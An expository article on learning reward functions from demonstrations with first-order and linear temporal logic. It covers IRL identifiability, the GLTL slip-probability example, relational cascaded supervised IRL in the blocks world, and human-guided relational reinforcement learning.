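# Learning reward functions from demonstrations in first-order logic and linear temporal logic

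## Rewards, demonstrations and the two logics

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which gives each step of a task a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that maximises the total. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function that would explain a set of demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from a person or machine performing the task.

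Most IRL methods return that reward as a list of weights or a neural network. A smaller number return a logical formula. Some of these use first-order logic, which describes objects and the relations between them, so a reward inferred from scenes with five objects still applies to scenes with fifteen. Others use linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes the order of events, so a reward can depend on earlier events as well as the present state.

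### What behaviour reveals about a reward

The usual model of a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition probabilities and the reward depend only on the current state and action, never on the route by which the agent got there. That restriction is what "Markov" refers to. A policy assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action, and an optimal policy maximises the expected value of

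R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now counts for 0.64.

IRL starts from the same model, but without R. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define the task as finding the reward that best explains an expert's policy or demonstrations. Their running example is a car that has to merge onto a congested freeway. A designer could give +1 whenever the difference in speed between two cars shrinks, but a good merge also needs a safe gap in front and behind, and every such addition means more tuning. Recorded traffic already contains the drivers' trade-offs. Arora and Doshi also repeat Stuart Russell's argument that a reward transfers better than a policy, because a copied policy may become useless if the noise in the environment changes, while the reward stays valid. This argument is a large part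 of the case for IRL, but it needs a qualification, which is given in the slip example below.

Russell and Andrew Ng noticed early on that the problem has too many answers. A reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any demonstration at all. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the perfectly optimal expert with a probabilistic one. Suppose the reward of a state is a weighted sum w · φ(s), where φ(s) lists the state's features (is this tile lava? is it a charging tile?) and w holds one weight per feature. In an environment without randomness, the probability of a trajectory ζ is then

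P(ζ | w) = exp( w · Σₜ φ(sₜ) ) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up the numerator over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities sum to one. If actions have random outcomes, the numerator also contains the probability of those outcomes.

A trajectory's probability is thus proportional to the exponential of its summed feature rewards. Two routes with the same total are equally likely. If the only two routes total 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73%. The method gets its name because, among all distributions over trajectories that reproduce the demonstrations' average feature totals, this one has the largest entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions to the data. To fit w, the algorithm raises the weight of a feature that appears in the demonstrations more often than the model predicts, lowers it if the feature appears less often, and stops when the demonstrated and predicted averages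 agree.

Under this model the all-zero reward no longer explains everything, since it would make every trajectory equally likely. Plenty of other rewards remain. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

where the expectation runs over the next state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, sets out a theorem that the econometricians Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 in their own vocabulary. It concerns an agent who picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value. For a fixed environment and discount, two rewards give this agent the same policy exactly when they differ by such a potential Φ. One direction is easy to see. Switching from R to R′ adds Φ(s) to the long-run value of every action available in s, and the agent's choice depends only on how those values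 compare with one another, so its behaviour stays the same.

Counting parameters also shows that demonstrations cannot determine a unique reward, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) makes explicit. With n states and k actions, a reward has n × k entries. A policy fixes only n × (k − 1) numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, one per state, however many demonstrations the learner collects.

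*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) lists further changes to the reward that cannot be detected from behaviour. When the reward may depend on where an action leads, one can move reward from one possible outcome to another as long as the average stays the same, and one can assign any reward to a transition that never occurs. If the expert always acts optimally, one can also multiply the reward by a positive constant. Two rewards with the same optimal behaviour in a given environment are policy-equivalent there, and the difference between them is harmless to someone who only wants a good policy for that environment. The difference matters when the environment changes, because a transition that was impossible during the demonstrations may become possible, and the arbitrary reward the learner assigned to it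 can then affect which policy is optimal.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* also proves that combining data from agents with different discount rates or different transition probabilities can determine the reward up to a constant. The alternative is to restrict the form of the reward, for example by requiring it to be expressed as a logical formula. This leaves fewer candidates, and the hope is that those that remain carry over to new environments.

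### Objects and relations

The standard toy domain for first-order logic is the blocks world, where an agent stacks and unstacks cubes on a floor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Relational Domains* (Munzer, Piot and colleagues, 2015) uses a version in which the objects are the cubes and the floor. It has six predicates, which are properties of objects or relations between them that are true or false in a given state: on(X, Y), cube(X), floor(X), red(X), blue(X) and clear(X), which is true if X is a cube with nothing on top of it.

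The capital letters are variables. Replacing them with particular objects gives a ground atom, such as on(a, b), which is either true or false at any moment. A state is the set of ground atoms that are true in it. If block a sits on block b, and b and c sit on the floor f, the state contains on(a, b), on(b, f), on(c, f), clear(a) and clear(c), along with the atoms for type and colour. The agent grounds the abstract action move(X, Y) in the same way, by choosing objects. The resulting action, such as move(a, c), is legal only when nothing lies on either block. A second action, wait(), leaves the state unchanged.

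Munzer and colleagues set two tasks in this world. The reward for "stack" is 1 when all the blocks form a stack and 0 otherwise, and the reward for "unstack" is 1 when every block is on the floor. First-order logic can express the unstack condition with two quantifiers, "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃):

∀X ( cube(X) → ∃Y ( floor(Y) ∧ on(X, Y) ) )

The formula means that for every object X, if X is a cube, then some object Y is the floor and X is on Y. It is lifted, meaning that it uses variables over objects instead of naming particular blocks. Its grounded counterpart for three blocks a, b and c and the floor f is on(a, f) ∧ on(b, f) ∧ on(c, f).

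With three blocks, the two versions agree in every state. If we add a fourth block, d, on top of a, the grounded formula is still true, so an agent that collects its reward has no reason to touch d. The lifted formula is false until d comes down. This failure motivates the first-order line of work, and it gets worse as the number of blocks grows. With n blocks there are n² ground atoms of the form on(X, Y), excluding blocks that sit on themselves. A reward with one weight per atom has 25 weights for five blocks and 225 for fifteen, and demonstrations with five blocks contain no information about the other 200.

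A reward written with variables can still fail to transfer. When Munzer and colleagues learned the unstack reward from demonstrations, they usually got one of two rewards. The first was high when no block lay on another, and the second was high when the number of clear blocks equalled the number of blocks in the training scenes. Neither refers to a block by name, and both are correct as long as the number of blocks stays the same, so demonstrations of that size cannot distinguish them, which is the ambiguity of IRL in relational form. With more or fewer blocks, the second reward is wrong.

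### Order in time

LTL formulas are built from atomic propositions, which are statements without variables that are true or false at each time step. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) gives the example of a mobile robot on a floor plan, with propositions including "lab", "kitchen", "charger" and "wifi" (within range of the router). A labelling function maps each raw state of the robot to the set of propositions that are true in that state. A short drive away from the charging station then becomes the sequence {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. A finite sequence like this is called a trace, and a temporal formula is either true or false of it.

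LTL formulas combine the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, if–then) with temporal operators. Amir Pnueli introduced LTL for verifying programs and interpreted it over infinite sequences, which suits programs meant to run forever. Demonstrations end, so learning from them mostly requires finite traces. The table gives the truth conditions on a finite trace, following *Tempus fugit* (Bisping, Loch and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser game where players cast spells by making temporal formulas true. Each future operator has a past counterpart.

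| Future operator | True at position i when | Past operator | True at position i when |
|---|---|---|---|
| next p | there is a position i + 1 and p holds at it | previous p | there is a position i − 1 and p holds at it |
| always p | p holds at i and at every later position | historically p | p holds at i and at every earlier position |
| eventually p | p holds at i or at some later position | once p | p holds at i or at some earlier position |
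| p until q | q holds at some position j, at or after i, and p holds from i up to the position before j | p since q | q holds at some position j, at or before i, and p holds from the position after j up to i |

"Next" and "until" are enough to define the other two future operators. "Eventually p" is the same as "true until p", and "always p" is the same as "not eventually not p".

Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, give an example that needs the past operators. A robot moves on a grid of coloured tiles. Yellow tiles recharge it, red tiles are lava, blue tiles are water and brown tiles dry it. It must reach a yellow tile without touching lava, and if it has stepped in water it must dry off before it recharges. The drying rule, as a formula, is

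historically ( (yellow ∧ once blue) → (¬blue since brown) )

At every step so far, if the robot is on yellow and has at some point been on blue, then it has not been on blue since it was last on brown. Take the four-step trace ∅, {blue}, {brown}, {yellow}, in which ∅ is a plain tile, and work from the inside out:

| Position | Propositions | once blue | ¬blue since brown | The if–then part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
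| 0 | none | false | false | true |
| 1 | blue | true | false | true |
| 2 | brown | true | true | true |
| 3 | yellow | true | true | true |

At positions 0 to 2 the robot is not on yellow, so the if–then part is true by default. At position 3 the robot is on yellow, having been on blue at position 1, so "¬blue since brown" has to hold. It holds because brown is true at position 2 and blue is false at position 3, the only later position. The if–then part is true at all four positions, so the whole formula is true at the end of the trace.

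Now suppose the robot steps back into the water after drying, which gives the trace ∅, {blue}, {brown}, {blue}, {yellow}. Brown last held at position 2, but blue held at position 3, so "¬blue since brown" is false at the final position and the formula fails. Both runs end on the same yellow tile. If the state records only the tile, a Markovian reward function gives the same reward for that tile in both runs. Adding history to the state can fix this, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that recording the whole history makes the number of states grow exponentially. They instead use a specification, which is a set of acceptable traces, and give a reward of 1 to traces in the set and 0 to all others. Here the set contains the traces that satisfy the formula. This reward is non-Markovian because it depends on the history and not only on the current state and action.

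Some familiar formulas change meaning on finite traces. Over an infinite sequence, "always eventually charger" requires the robot to keep returning to the charger forever. On a finite trace, it requires only that the robot be at the charger at the last position, because no later position can satisfy "eventually" there. "Next" also needs a convention for the last position. In the table, it is false there. De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, use a weak "next" that is always true at the last position, and a separate "strong next" that matches the table.

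Two results on expressive power bear on the choice of language. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) shows that LTL over finite traces is as expressive as first-order logic over finite traces. The variables of that first-order logic range over positions in time, not over objects such as blocks or cups, so the equivalence does not give LTL variables for objects. *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo et al., 2020) shows that formulas with only past operators express as much as formulas with only future ones, although translating between the two takes a lot of computation. Past formulas are practical for rewards because their truth at a given step depends only on what has already happened, so they can be evaluated without waiting for the rest of the trace.

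### One slip probability, and no penalty that works

A good reward at the goal and a bad one in the bad states can fail to capture even a simple instruction such as "avoid the bad states until you reach the goal". Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, built a small MDP in which this happens. The agent has two actions in the start state. Action a₁ takes it through a bad state b₁ for one step and then to the goal g. Action a₂ takes it to a harmless state and then to the goal with probability 1 − p, but with probability p the agent enters another bad state, b₂, and stays there forever. The aim is to maximise the chance of reaching g without entering a bad state. That chance is zero under a₁ and 1 − p under a₂, so a₂ is the right choice for every p below 1.

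Give the goal a reward of +1, give every bad state −r, and set the discount to 0.8. The goal is two steps away and counts for 0.64. One visit to b₁ costs 0.8r. Staying in b₂ forever costs (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …)r, which is 4r. The two actions are therefore worth

a₁: 0.64 − 0.8r

a₂: 0.64(1 − p) − 4pr

and a₂ comes out ahead exactly when r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p. How large the penalty has to be depends on the slip probability:

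| Slip probability p | Penalty r that makes a₂ optimal |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | more than 0.053 |
| 0.10 | more than 0.16 |
| 0.15 | more than 0.48 |
| 0.19 | more than 3.04 |
| 0.20 and above | none |

At p = 0.1, the agent prefers a₂ only if the reward for a bad state is below −0.16. At p = 0.3, no penalty makes it prefer a₂. The expected discounted number of steps in a bad state is 5p times as large under a₂ as under a₁, which makes a single certain visit, so a heavier penalty no longer favours a₂ once p reaches 0.2. Littman and colleagues note in a footnote that the only way to make a₂ preferable at p = 0.3 is to set the penalty r below −0.48. This gives the agent a positive reward of more than 0.48 for each step in a bad state, which they note rewards it for bumping into things. Xie, Gao and Zhu (2020), in *Generalized Inverse Planning*, get the sign wrong when they retell the example, as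 if a penalty stronger than 0.48 would work. With a reward of −0.5 in the bad states at p = 0.3, a₁ is still worth more than a₂ (0.24 compared with −0.152).

A Markovian reward can still make a₂ optimal for every p if it treats the two bad states differently, with −1 for b₁ and 0 for b₂. But someone has to know the map to write it, and it is useless on another map. The example shows a failure only for rewards that assign one number to the property "bad", which are the kind one would hope to reuse. Russell's argument needs this qualification too, since a change in slip probability is a change in the noise of the environment.

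In LTL the instruction is ¬b until g. The trace for a₁, which is ∅, {b}, {g}, violates it at the second position. The trace for a₂ without a slip, which is ∅, ∅, {g}, satisfies it. An agent that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula picks a₂ whatever p is, and no parameters need tuning. Littman and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, since a reward for the formula can depend on whether a bad state has already occurred. If the agent receives the reward of 1 at the goal only when it has met no bad state, a₁ is worth 0 and a₂ is worth 0.64(1 − p). This example needs one bit of memory, and finite automata provide the memory needed for temporal formulas in general.

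Littman and colleagues concede that their MDP is a little contrived, though they report the same effect in large, natural state spaces. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues show a similar failure in a learned reward. They ran maximum-entropy IRL on demonstrations of the "recharge and avoid lava" task, with features for lava, charging tiles and being wet. With a discount of 0.69, an agent that optimised the learned reward avoided the lava and recharged. When they removed one charging tile from the grid, the same reward and discount made a path through the lava optimal. Another discount factor might have prevented this, but a person would have had to notice the problem and search for one.

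Littman and colleagues use the formula "always g" to show a weakness of plain LTL. Suppose one action keeps the agent in the good state with probability 1 and another does so with probability slightly below 1. Over an infinite run, the first satisfies the formula with certainty and the second almost surely violates it, yet no fixed number of trials is enough to tell the two actions apart. Their remedy, geometric LTL, gives each temporal operator a constant chance of expiring at every step. Using traces of a fixed length also reduces the problem, because a tiny difference in probability then has only a small effect.

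Xie and colleagues sorted earlier attempts to give rewards a logical structure into two regimes. One uses first-order logic for lifting, as in *Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Dzeroski, De Raedt and Driessens, 2001), and the other uses LTL for non-Markovian rewards, as in the work of Littman and colleagues. Xie and colleagues note that Munzer and colleagues and Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues learn such rewards from demonstrations, but that each group stays within one regime.

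The first-order unstack formula covers any number of blocks, but it is evaluated on one state at a time, so it cannot require that the red blocks come down before the blue ones. The temporal drying rule can depend on past states, but its propositions describe a single robot, so adding a second to the grid would require new propositions and a new formula. Xie and colleagues proposed a single probabilistic model to cover both kinds of formula.

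## Learning a reward over objects and relations

To learn a reward like the lifted unstack formula, a program needs a task description that contains objects and relations, such as a relational MDP. The designer of a relational MDP lists objects, predicates and action types, which generate the states (sets of true ground atoms) and the grounded actions, as in the blocks world. Transition probabilities, reward and discount factor work as in any other MDP. *Fitted Q-Learning for Relational Domains* (Das, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) also assumes a closed world, in which any atom missing from the state counts as false.

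The description stays short while the number of states grows rapidly as blocks are added. Two blocks have three arrangements (a on b, b on a, or both on the floor) and three blocks have 13. Munzer and colleagues count 501 states for five blocks and 6.6 × 10¹³ for fifteen. Demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of the states for fifteen blocks, so whatever the program learns has to apply to states that aren't in the data, including states with more objects than any that are.

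### Trees that test for objects

Relational reinforcement learning works on the forward problem, in which a designer supplies the reward and the program looks for good behaviour. The central quantity is the optimal value Q*(s, a), which is the expected discounted total from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over b of Q*(s′, b) ]

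where the expectation runs over the next state s′ and b ranges over the actions available there. An action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action that can follow it.

In a small MDP, a table can hold these values. Dzeroski and colleagues instead fitted a single first-order regression tree to them, and Das and colleagues later used a sum of many small trees. In one of their test domains, trucks carry goods between cities. Their example tree for the unload action first tests whether a truck B is in the destination city D, and gives the highest value to states that pass. Because B and D are variables, the same tree covers any number of trucks and cities.

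TILDE (top-down induction of logical decision trees), which Hendrik Blockeel and Luc De Raedt published in 1998, grows such trees. An ordinary decision tree splits a data set by testing fixed columns, such as "is the temperature above 20?". A state with a varying number of objects has no fixed columns, so each test in TILDE is an atom with variables. The test on(X, Y) succeeds if at least one pair of objects in the state makes it true. Later tests on the branch where it succeeds can refer to the same X and Y, but those on the other branch cannot, because no such pair exists there. The program picks the best test for the whole data set, splits the data, and repeats this on each part. In a regression tree, the leaves hold numbers.

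A tree with two tests, on(X, Y) followed by cube(Y), can represent the unstack reward. If some pair of objects passes both tests, a block lies on another block and the tree returns 0. Otherwise it returns 1. Every block has to lie on something, so in that case all the blocks are on the floor, as the formula with "for all" and "there exists" requires. Each test checks only whether certain objects exist, and the "for all" comes from the branch taken when no objects pass.

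Munzer and colleagues also let TILDE's tests use counts, such as the number of objects X that satisfy clear(X). Counting makes some rewards very compact, but it also made possible the incorrect unstack reward, which depended on the number of clear blocks in the training scenes.

### From expert actions to scores

Munzer and colleagues learned a reward, in the form of a TILDE tree, from the expert's actions. Maximum-entropy IRL was poorly suited to this because it has to solve the MDP again each time it adjusts the reward's weights, which is slow with many states, and because it assumes the reward is a weighted sum over a fixed list of features. They started instead from cascaded supervised IRL (CSI), which splits the job into a classification problem and a regression problem and never has to solve an MDP. *A cascaded supervised learning approach to inverse reinforcement learning* (Klein,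 Piot and colleagues, 2013) tested CSI on a highway driving simulator and on the mountain car problem, a standard control benchmark. CSI works with any classifier and any regression method, so a relational version needs only relational replacements for the two.

The classifier predicts the expert's action from the state. For this Munzer and colleagues reimplemented an algorithm called TBRIL, which Natarajan, Joshi and colleagues (2011), in *Imitation Learning in Relational Domains*, had developed to copy an expert's policy. TBRIL gives each available action a score ψ(s, a) and turns the scores into probabilities:

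P(a | s) = exp ψ(s, a) / Σ_b exp ψ(s, b)

At first all actions are equally likely. The algorithm then computes an error for every action in every recorded state. If P is the action's current probability, the error is 1 − P for the action the expert took and −P for each of the others. With four actions available, the first-round errors are +0.75 for the expert's action and −0.25 for the other three. The algorithm fits a small relational tree to these errors, uses it to correct the scores, and recomputes the probabilities. The next tree fits the errors that remain. This is gradient boosting with first-order tests in place of the usual ones. Natarajan and colleagues typically used 20 rounds and trees at most three levels deep. Munzer and colleagues used 10 trees with a maximum depth of four.

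TBRIL imitates experts well. In one experiment, the expert took blocks off towers until none was more than three blocks high. Natarajan and colleagues trained on problems with 5 to 15 blocks and tested on problems with 25, where a policy without variables would have to represent 303,600 possible towers of four. They measured how closely each method matched the expert's choices by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match. TBRIL's boosted trees scored higher than a single TILDE tree, however many demonstrations they used. Boosted trees without variables stayed below 0.35. The same ranking held in three other domains: a grid game, traffic lights and a simulated football attack.

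Natarajan and colleagues also argued that imitation is often better than inferring a reward. Inferring a reward makes sense when a simple reward explains the behaviour and the learner can optimise it. A chess learner can pick up a few good opening moves by imitation, but working out those moves from the aim of winning is far harder. The experiments of Munzer and colleagues partly support this argument, as the comparison across numbers of blocks below shows.

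### Inverting the Bellman equation

After training, the classifier has a score q(s, a) for every state and action, and the action with the highest score is usually the one that the expert would take. An optimal value function has the same property, since an optimal agent takes the action with the highest Q*. CSI therefore treats q as the optimal value function of an unknown reward and solves the Bellman equation for that reward:

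R(s, a) = q(s, a) − γ E[ max over b of q(s′, b) ]

Each scoring function q determines exactly one reward R, so no search over rewards is needed. Always taking the action that q scores highest is optimal for R. If the classifier reproduces the expert's choices, the expert is also optimal for R. Klein and colleagues proved that the expert is still nearly optimal for R when the classifier is good but imperfect.

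We can do this by hand for a world with two blocks, a and b, and the floor f. The expert performs the unstack task, moving a to the floor when a is on b and waiting when both blocks are on the floor. (The state with b on a is a mirror image, and a classifier that uses variables gives it the same scores.) Let γ be 0.5, and suppose the classifier produced the scores in the third column below. The last two columns show the reward after two shifts, which are explained after the table.

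| State | Action | q | Best q in the next state | R | R with shift A | R with shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a on b | move(a, f) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a on b | wait | 0 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| both on the floor | wait | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| both on the floor | move(a, b) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 |

For move(a, f), the next state has both blocks on the floor, where the best score is 1, so the reward is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0. Waiting with a on b leaves the state unchanged, and the best score there is 0.5, so the reward is 0 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. The rewards in the other two rows are calculated the same way.

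If actions have random outcomes, computing the expectation requires the transition probabilities. Munzer and colleagues avoid needing them by computing q(s, a) − γ max q(s′, b) for each recorded transition and letting the regression average the results. Suppose move(a, f) fails one time in five and leaves a where it was. The successful attempts then give 0, the failures give 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the average is 0.05. Because the algorithm computes rewards from recorded transitions, it also needs transitions from someone other than the expert. If the expert never makes a bad move, the expert's data contain no next state for that move, so the algorithm can't compute a reward value for it.

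The four rewards in the R column are all different, which makes them hard for a tree with a few leaves to fit. But the classifier determines only how the scores within one state compare, so adding any number t(s) to all the scores in state s does not change the predicted action. The reward then becomes R(s, a) + t(s) − γ E[t(s′)]. This is the potential-based change that cannot be detected from behavioural data, so Munzer and colleagues choose the t that makes the reward easiest to fit. They do this by minimising the entropy of the reward values, which is low when a few values account for all the data. They represent t as a vector with one entry per state in the data and search for it with a simplified version of CMA-ES, an optimiser that improves a population of random guesses.

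Shift A adds 0.5 to the scores when a is on b and 1 when both blocks are on the floor. The four rewards become 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. The result is the true reward for the task, which is 1 if every block is on the floor and 0 otherwise.

Shift B adds nothing when a is on b and subtracts 0.5 when both blocks are on the floor. The resulting reward also has two values and an entropy of 1 bit. But it is 0.25 for whatever the expert would do and −0.25 for anything else, so it just encodes the expert's policy. The two rewards are policy-equivalent, and the entropy criterion does not favor either. They can still lead to different behavior when the world changes. If someone glues a to b, an agent with the shift-B reward keeps trying to move a forever because it gets 0.25 for each attempt, while an agent with the shift-A reward has no reason to try.

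Tree size favours the shift-A reward, which only requires a test of whether the blocks are on the floor, while the shift-B reward also requires a test of the action. A strict depth limit therefore biases the learner towards rewards that describe the goal, but does not guarantee that it will learn one.

The scores in this example were also convenient, because the expert's action scored 0.5 higher than the alternative in both states, exactly the difference in long-run value under the true reward. A real classifier's margins depend on how cleanly its trees separate the actions. If the margin were 0.5 in one state and 0.7 in the other, no shift could remove the dependence on the action in both states, and the tree would have to approximate.

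A different model of the expert avoids this problem. If the expert picks each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value, then the logarithms of the action probabilities equal those values up to a shift per state, so the margins are informative. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut, 2025) uses this model in a non-relational method that also relies on classification and regression. It handles the remaining shift with a normalisation, for example by fixing the reward of one chosen action in every state. In the two-block world, setting the reward for waiting to 0 gives +1 for unstacking and −1 for stacking, which is yet another reward with the same optimal behaviour. A normalisation makes the answer unique, but a person has to choose it, and the choice affects how the reward carries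 over to a changed world.

The last step of relational CSI fits a TILDE tree to the shifted reward values. In the main experiments this tree had a maximum depth of four.

### Stacking and unstacking

The experiments used the stack and unstack tasks from the blocks world. For each task, Munzer and colleagues wrote the target reward, computed an optimal policy for it and used that policy as the expert. Each demonstration began in a random state and ended when the expert first chose to wait. The random data consisted of single transitions from random states. They added the expert's transitions to these so that the regression data included the expert waiting in a goal state. They then computed the optimal policy for the learned reward and compared its long-run value under the target reward with the expert's. They repeated every experiment 100 times.

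The learned rewards gave good results on both tasks with 15 demonstrations and 300 random transitions, and the later experiments mostly used these amounts. The entropy step improved performance at every amount of data tested.

Next they trained on scenes with four, five or six blocks and tested on each of these sizes. The stack reward performed almost as well when the number of blocks changed. The unstack reward did clearly worse, because some of the learned trees tested for a fixed number of clear blocks instead of checking whether one block was on another. The stack goal can also be described by the number of clear blocks, but a single tower has exactly one clear block however many blocks it contains. In the unstack goal every block is clear, so the number of clear blocks changes with the size of the scene.

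Using demonstrations with different numbers of blocks largely solved the problem. Suppose the learner has seen only four-block scenes and concludes that the goal is four clear blocks. A five-block scene with one tower of two and three single blocks also has four clear blocks, but the task is unfinished. Once the data contain both sizes, checking for four clear blocks no longer separates finished from unfinished scenes, but checking for a block on a block still does. More demonstrations of one size would not have helped, because the learner needed scenes on which the two tests disagree. Rewards learned from a mixture of four-block and five-block demonstrations transferred to six blocks. A tree could still check the number of blocks first and then look for the matching number of clear blocks, so mixing sizes makes the wrong reward more complicated without ruling it out.

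Munzer and colleagues also compared the learned reward with TBRIL's copy of the policy. When only the number of blocks changed, learning the reward brought no advantage. A relational policy can already be as general as the reward, so learning the reward could add little. For example, the rule "move any clear block that lies on another block to the floor" works for five blocks and for fifteen. In a representation without variables, learning the reward would be expected to help, because a copied policy gives no guidance in states absent from the demonstrations.

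The result was different when the effects of the actions changed. The agent first used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method for estimating Q*, with the learned reward, starting from the classifier's scores. After 50 epochs of 1,000 interactions each, one block became immovable, so the only way to build a tower was to put the other blocks on top of it. The agent recovered a satisfactory policy, while TBRIL's performance stayed low because it had no way to improve its copied policy.

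This supports Russell's argument that rewards transfer better than policies, at least for this kind of change. In the comparison, however, only the reward learner practised in the changed world. The imitator could not have used that practice, because a copied policy has no measure of success. A reward learner with neither practice nor an accurate model to plan with would not have had the same advantage.

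Limiting the reward tree to two levels instead of four improved performance after the block became immovable. Munzer and colleagues describe the limit as a naive way to make the reward more general. The tree they print for the stack task suggests one reason it might help. It gives the highest reward to waiting when exactly one block is clear, which is the goal, but it also penalises putting blocks on the floor, especially when the tower is complete. That penalty reflects the expert's behaviour and is not part of the target reward. An agent that has to rebuild its tower on a different block may need to put some blocks on the floor first, and a shallower tree has less room for such penalties.

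### Fifteen blocks

Computing exact long-run values takes a lot of computation with fifteen blocks, so Munzer and colleagues instead sampled 1,000 states and measured the share in which every action that was optimal under the learned reward was also optimal for the expert.

Training directly on fifteen blocks gave mediocre results, even with 1,000 random transitions. On the stack task, the classifier reached only about 0.8 because the value function it has to represent is very complex at that size, and the learned reward reached no more than 0.85. On the unstack task, the classifier was perfect but the reward still reached only about 0.85, so the shortfall must come from the later steps. Limiting the tree to two levels worsened results on the stack task because it removed important parts of a reward that was already inaccurate.

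Training on a mix of four-block and five-block scenes worked far better. With trees of at most two levels, the learned rewards scored above 0.98 on fifteen blocks for both tasks. The planner PROST then used these rewards to plan in the fifteen-block world. A plan counted as successful if it reached a goal state within the first 40 steps and stayed there for at least four steps. More than 95% of the plans succeeded across ten learned rewards, each tested from ten random starting states.

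The paper's best evidence for learning with variables is that the small scenes gave a more accurate reward for fifteen blocks than fifteen-block data did. They worked better because the classifier had an easier function to learn and the random transitions covered much more of the state space. Learning from small scenes depends on the goal looking the same at every size. A task that only makes sense with many blocks, such as building three towers of five, has no four-block version to learn from.

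The setting was favourable in other ways. The six given predicates can express both targets, and the expert was an exact solution of the MDP, so the demonstrations contained no mistakes. Human demonstrations would contain some, and a classifier trained on inconsistent choices has smaller and less reliable margins from which to compute a reward. All the tests used one toy domain. The learned tree also takes only one state and one action as input, so it can't take earlier steps into account. For future work, Munzer and colleagues proposed more complex problems, interactive learning and learning the symbols together with the task.

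### Human guidance since then

Much of the later work on relational learning with people has used teachers to improve behaviour, with a reward or goal supplied in advance. An early example, from the same year as relational CSI, is *Relational Reinforcement Learning with Guided Demonstrations* (Martínez, Alenyà and Torras, 2015), in which a robot was given a goal and learned relational rules for the preconditions and effects of its actions. The robot could ask a teacher for a demonstration, but only when it expected a significant improvement, since a teacher's time is more valuable than a robot's. It also told the teacher which parts of its model might be missing. The test tasks included assembling an industrial part with pegs, a shaft and a pendulum, some of which had to be inserted before others. In some domains the demonstrations and the analysis of the rules cut exploration by up to 60%,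 and in others they raised the success rate by 35%.

*Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (Golivand, Shindo and colleagues, 2025) combines the boosted value trees of Das and colleagues with questions to a human expert. After each round of training, the system, RAEL, finds the state in which its policy is least certain and asks the expert what to do there. The expert names one or more preferred actions and can mark which predicates matter. In the Atari game Seaquest, for example, the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. Asked about a state with two divers in view and little oxygen left, the expert answers "move up" and marks only the predicate for low oxygen. The advice then applies to every state with low oxygen, wherever the divers are. RAEL follows stored advice only some of the time, so it is not permanently tied to bad advice.

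There were only three questions for the game Kangaroo, and five each for Seaquest and for stacking in the blocks world. After 300,000 training steps, RAEL averaged a return of 55 in Kangaroo, where all three comparison methods scored 0, and 110 in Seaquest, where the best of them scored 20. Two of those methods rely heavily on neural networks, which usually need millions of steps, so the comparison is stronger evidence that RAEL learns quickly than that it would reach a higher return with longer training. Golivand and colleagues had also removed most of the threats from both games.

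They also checked how many rules from a reference list each learned policy satisfied:

| Advice | Kangaroo, with a monkey as a threat | Seaquest, simplified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 21% |
| Preferred actions only | 75% | 44% |
| Preferred actions and relevant predicates | 100% | 75% |

Naming the relevant predicates raises the score substantially, but the score is a rough measure. The Kangaroo list has only four rules, and GPT-5 wrote the lists as its prediction of good play. A high score therefore means agreement with GPT-5's predictions and is little evidence of what a human player would want.

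Before they turned to questions, Golivand and colleagues tried giving the Kangaroo agent a fixed rule, "go up whenever you are on a ladder", and raised the value of that action accordingly. Without any advice, the agent had learned to play the simplified game almost perfectly. With the rule, it learned to climb down the ladder so that it could climb up again, and got stuck in this loop. The shift t(s) in relational CSI adds the same amount to the value of every action in a state, so it leaves the best action unchanged. Raising the value of a single action, as the ladder rule did, can change which action is best, even when the advice is sensible.

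RAEL also does not require someone to supply every state in symbolic form, because a separate program extracts the objects from the game's images. The set of predicates still limits what it can learn. Golivand and colleagues point out that images of a kangaroo to the left of a ladder all become the same leftOfLadder atom, regardless of how far away the kangaroo is, which way it faces, or whether it is crouching or jumping. A policy or reward defined on the atoms is therefore the same for all these images, even if the expert treated them differently.

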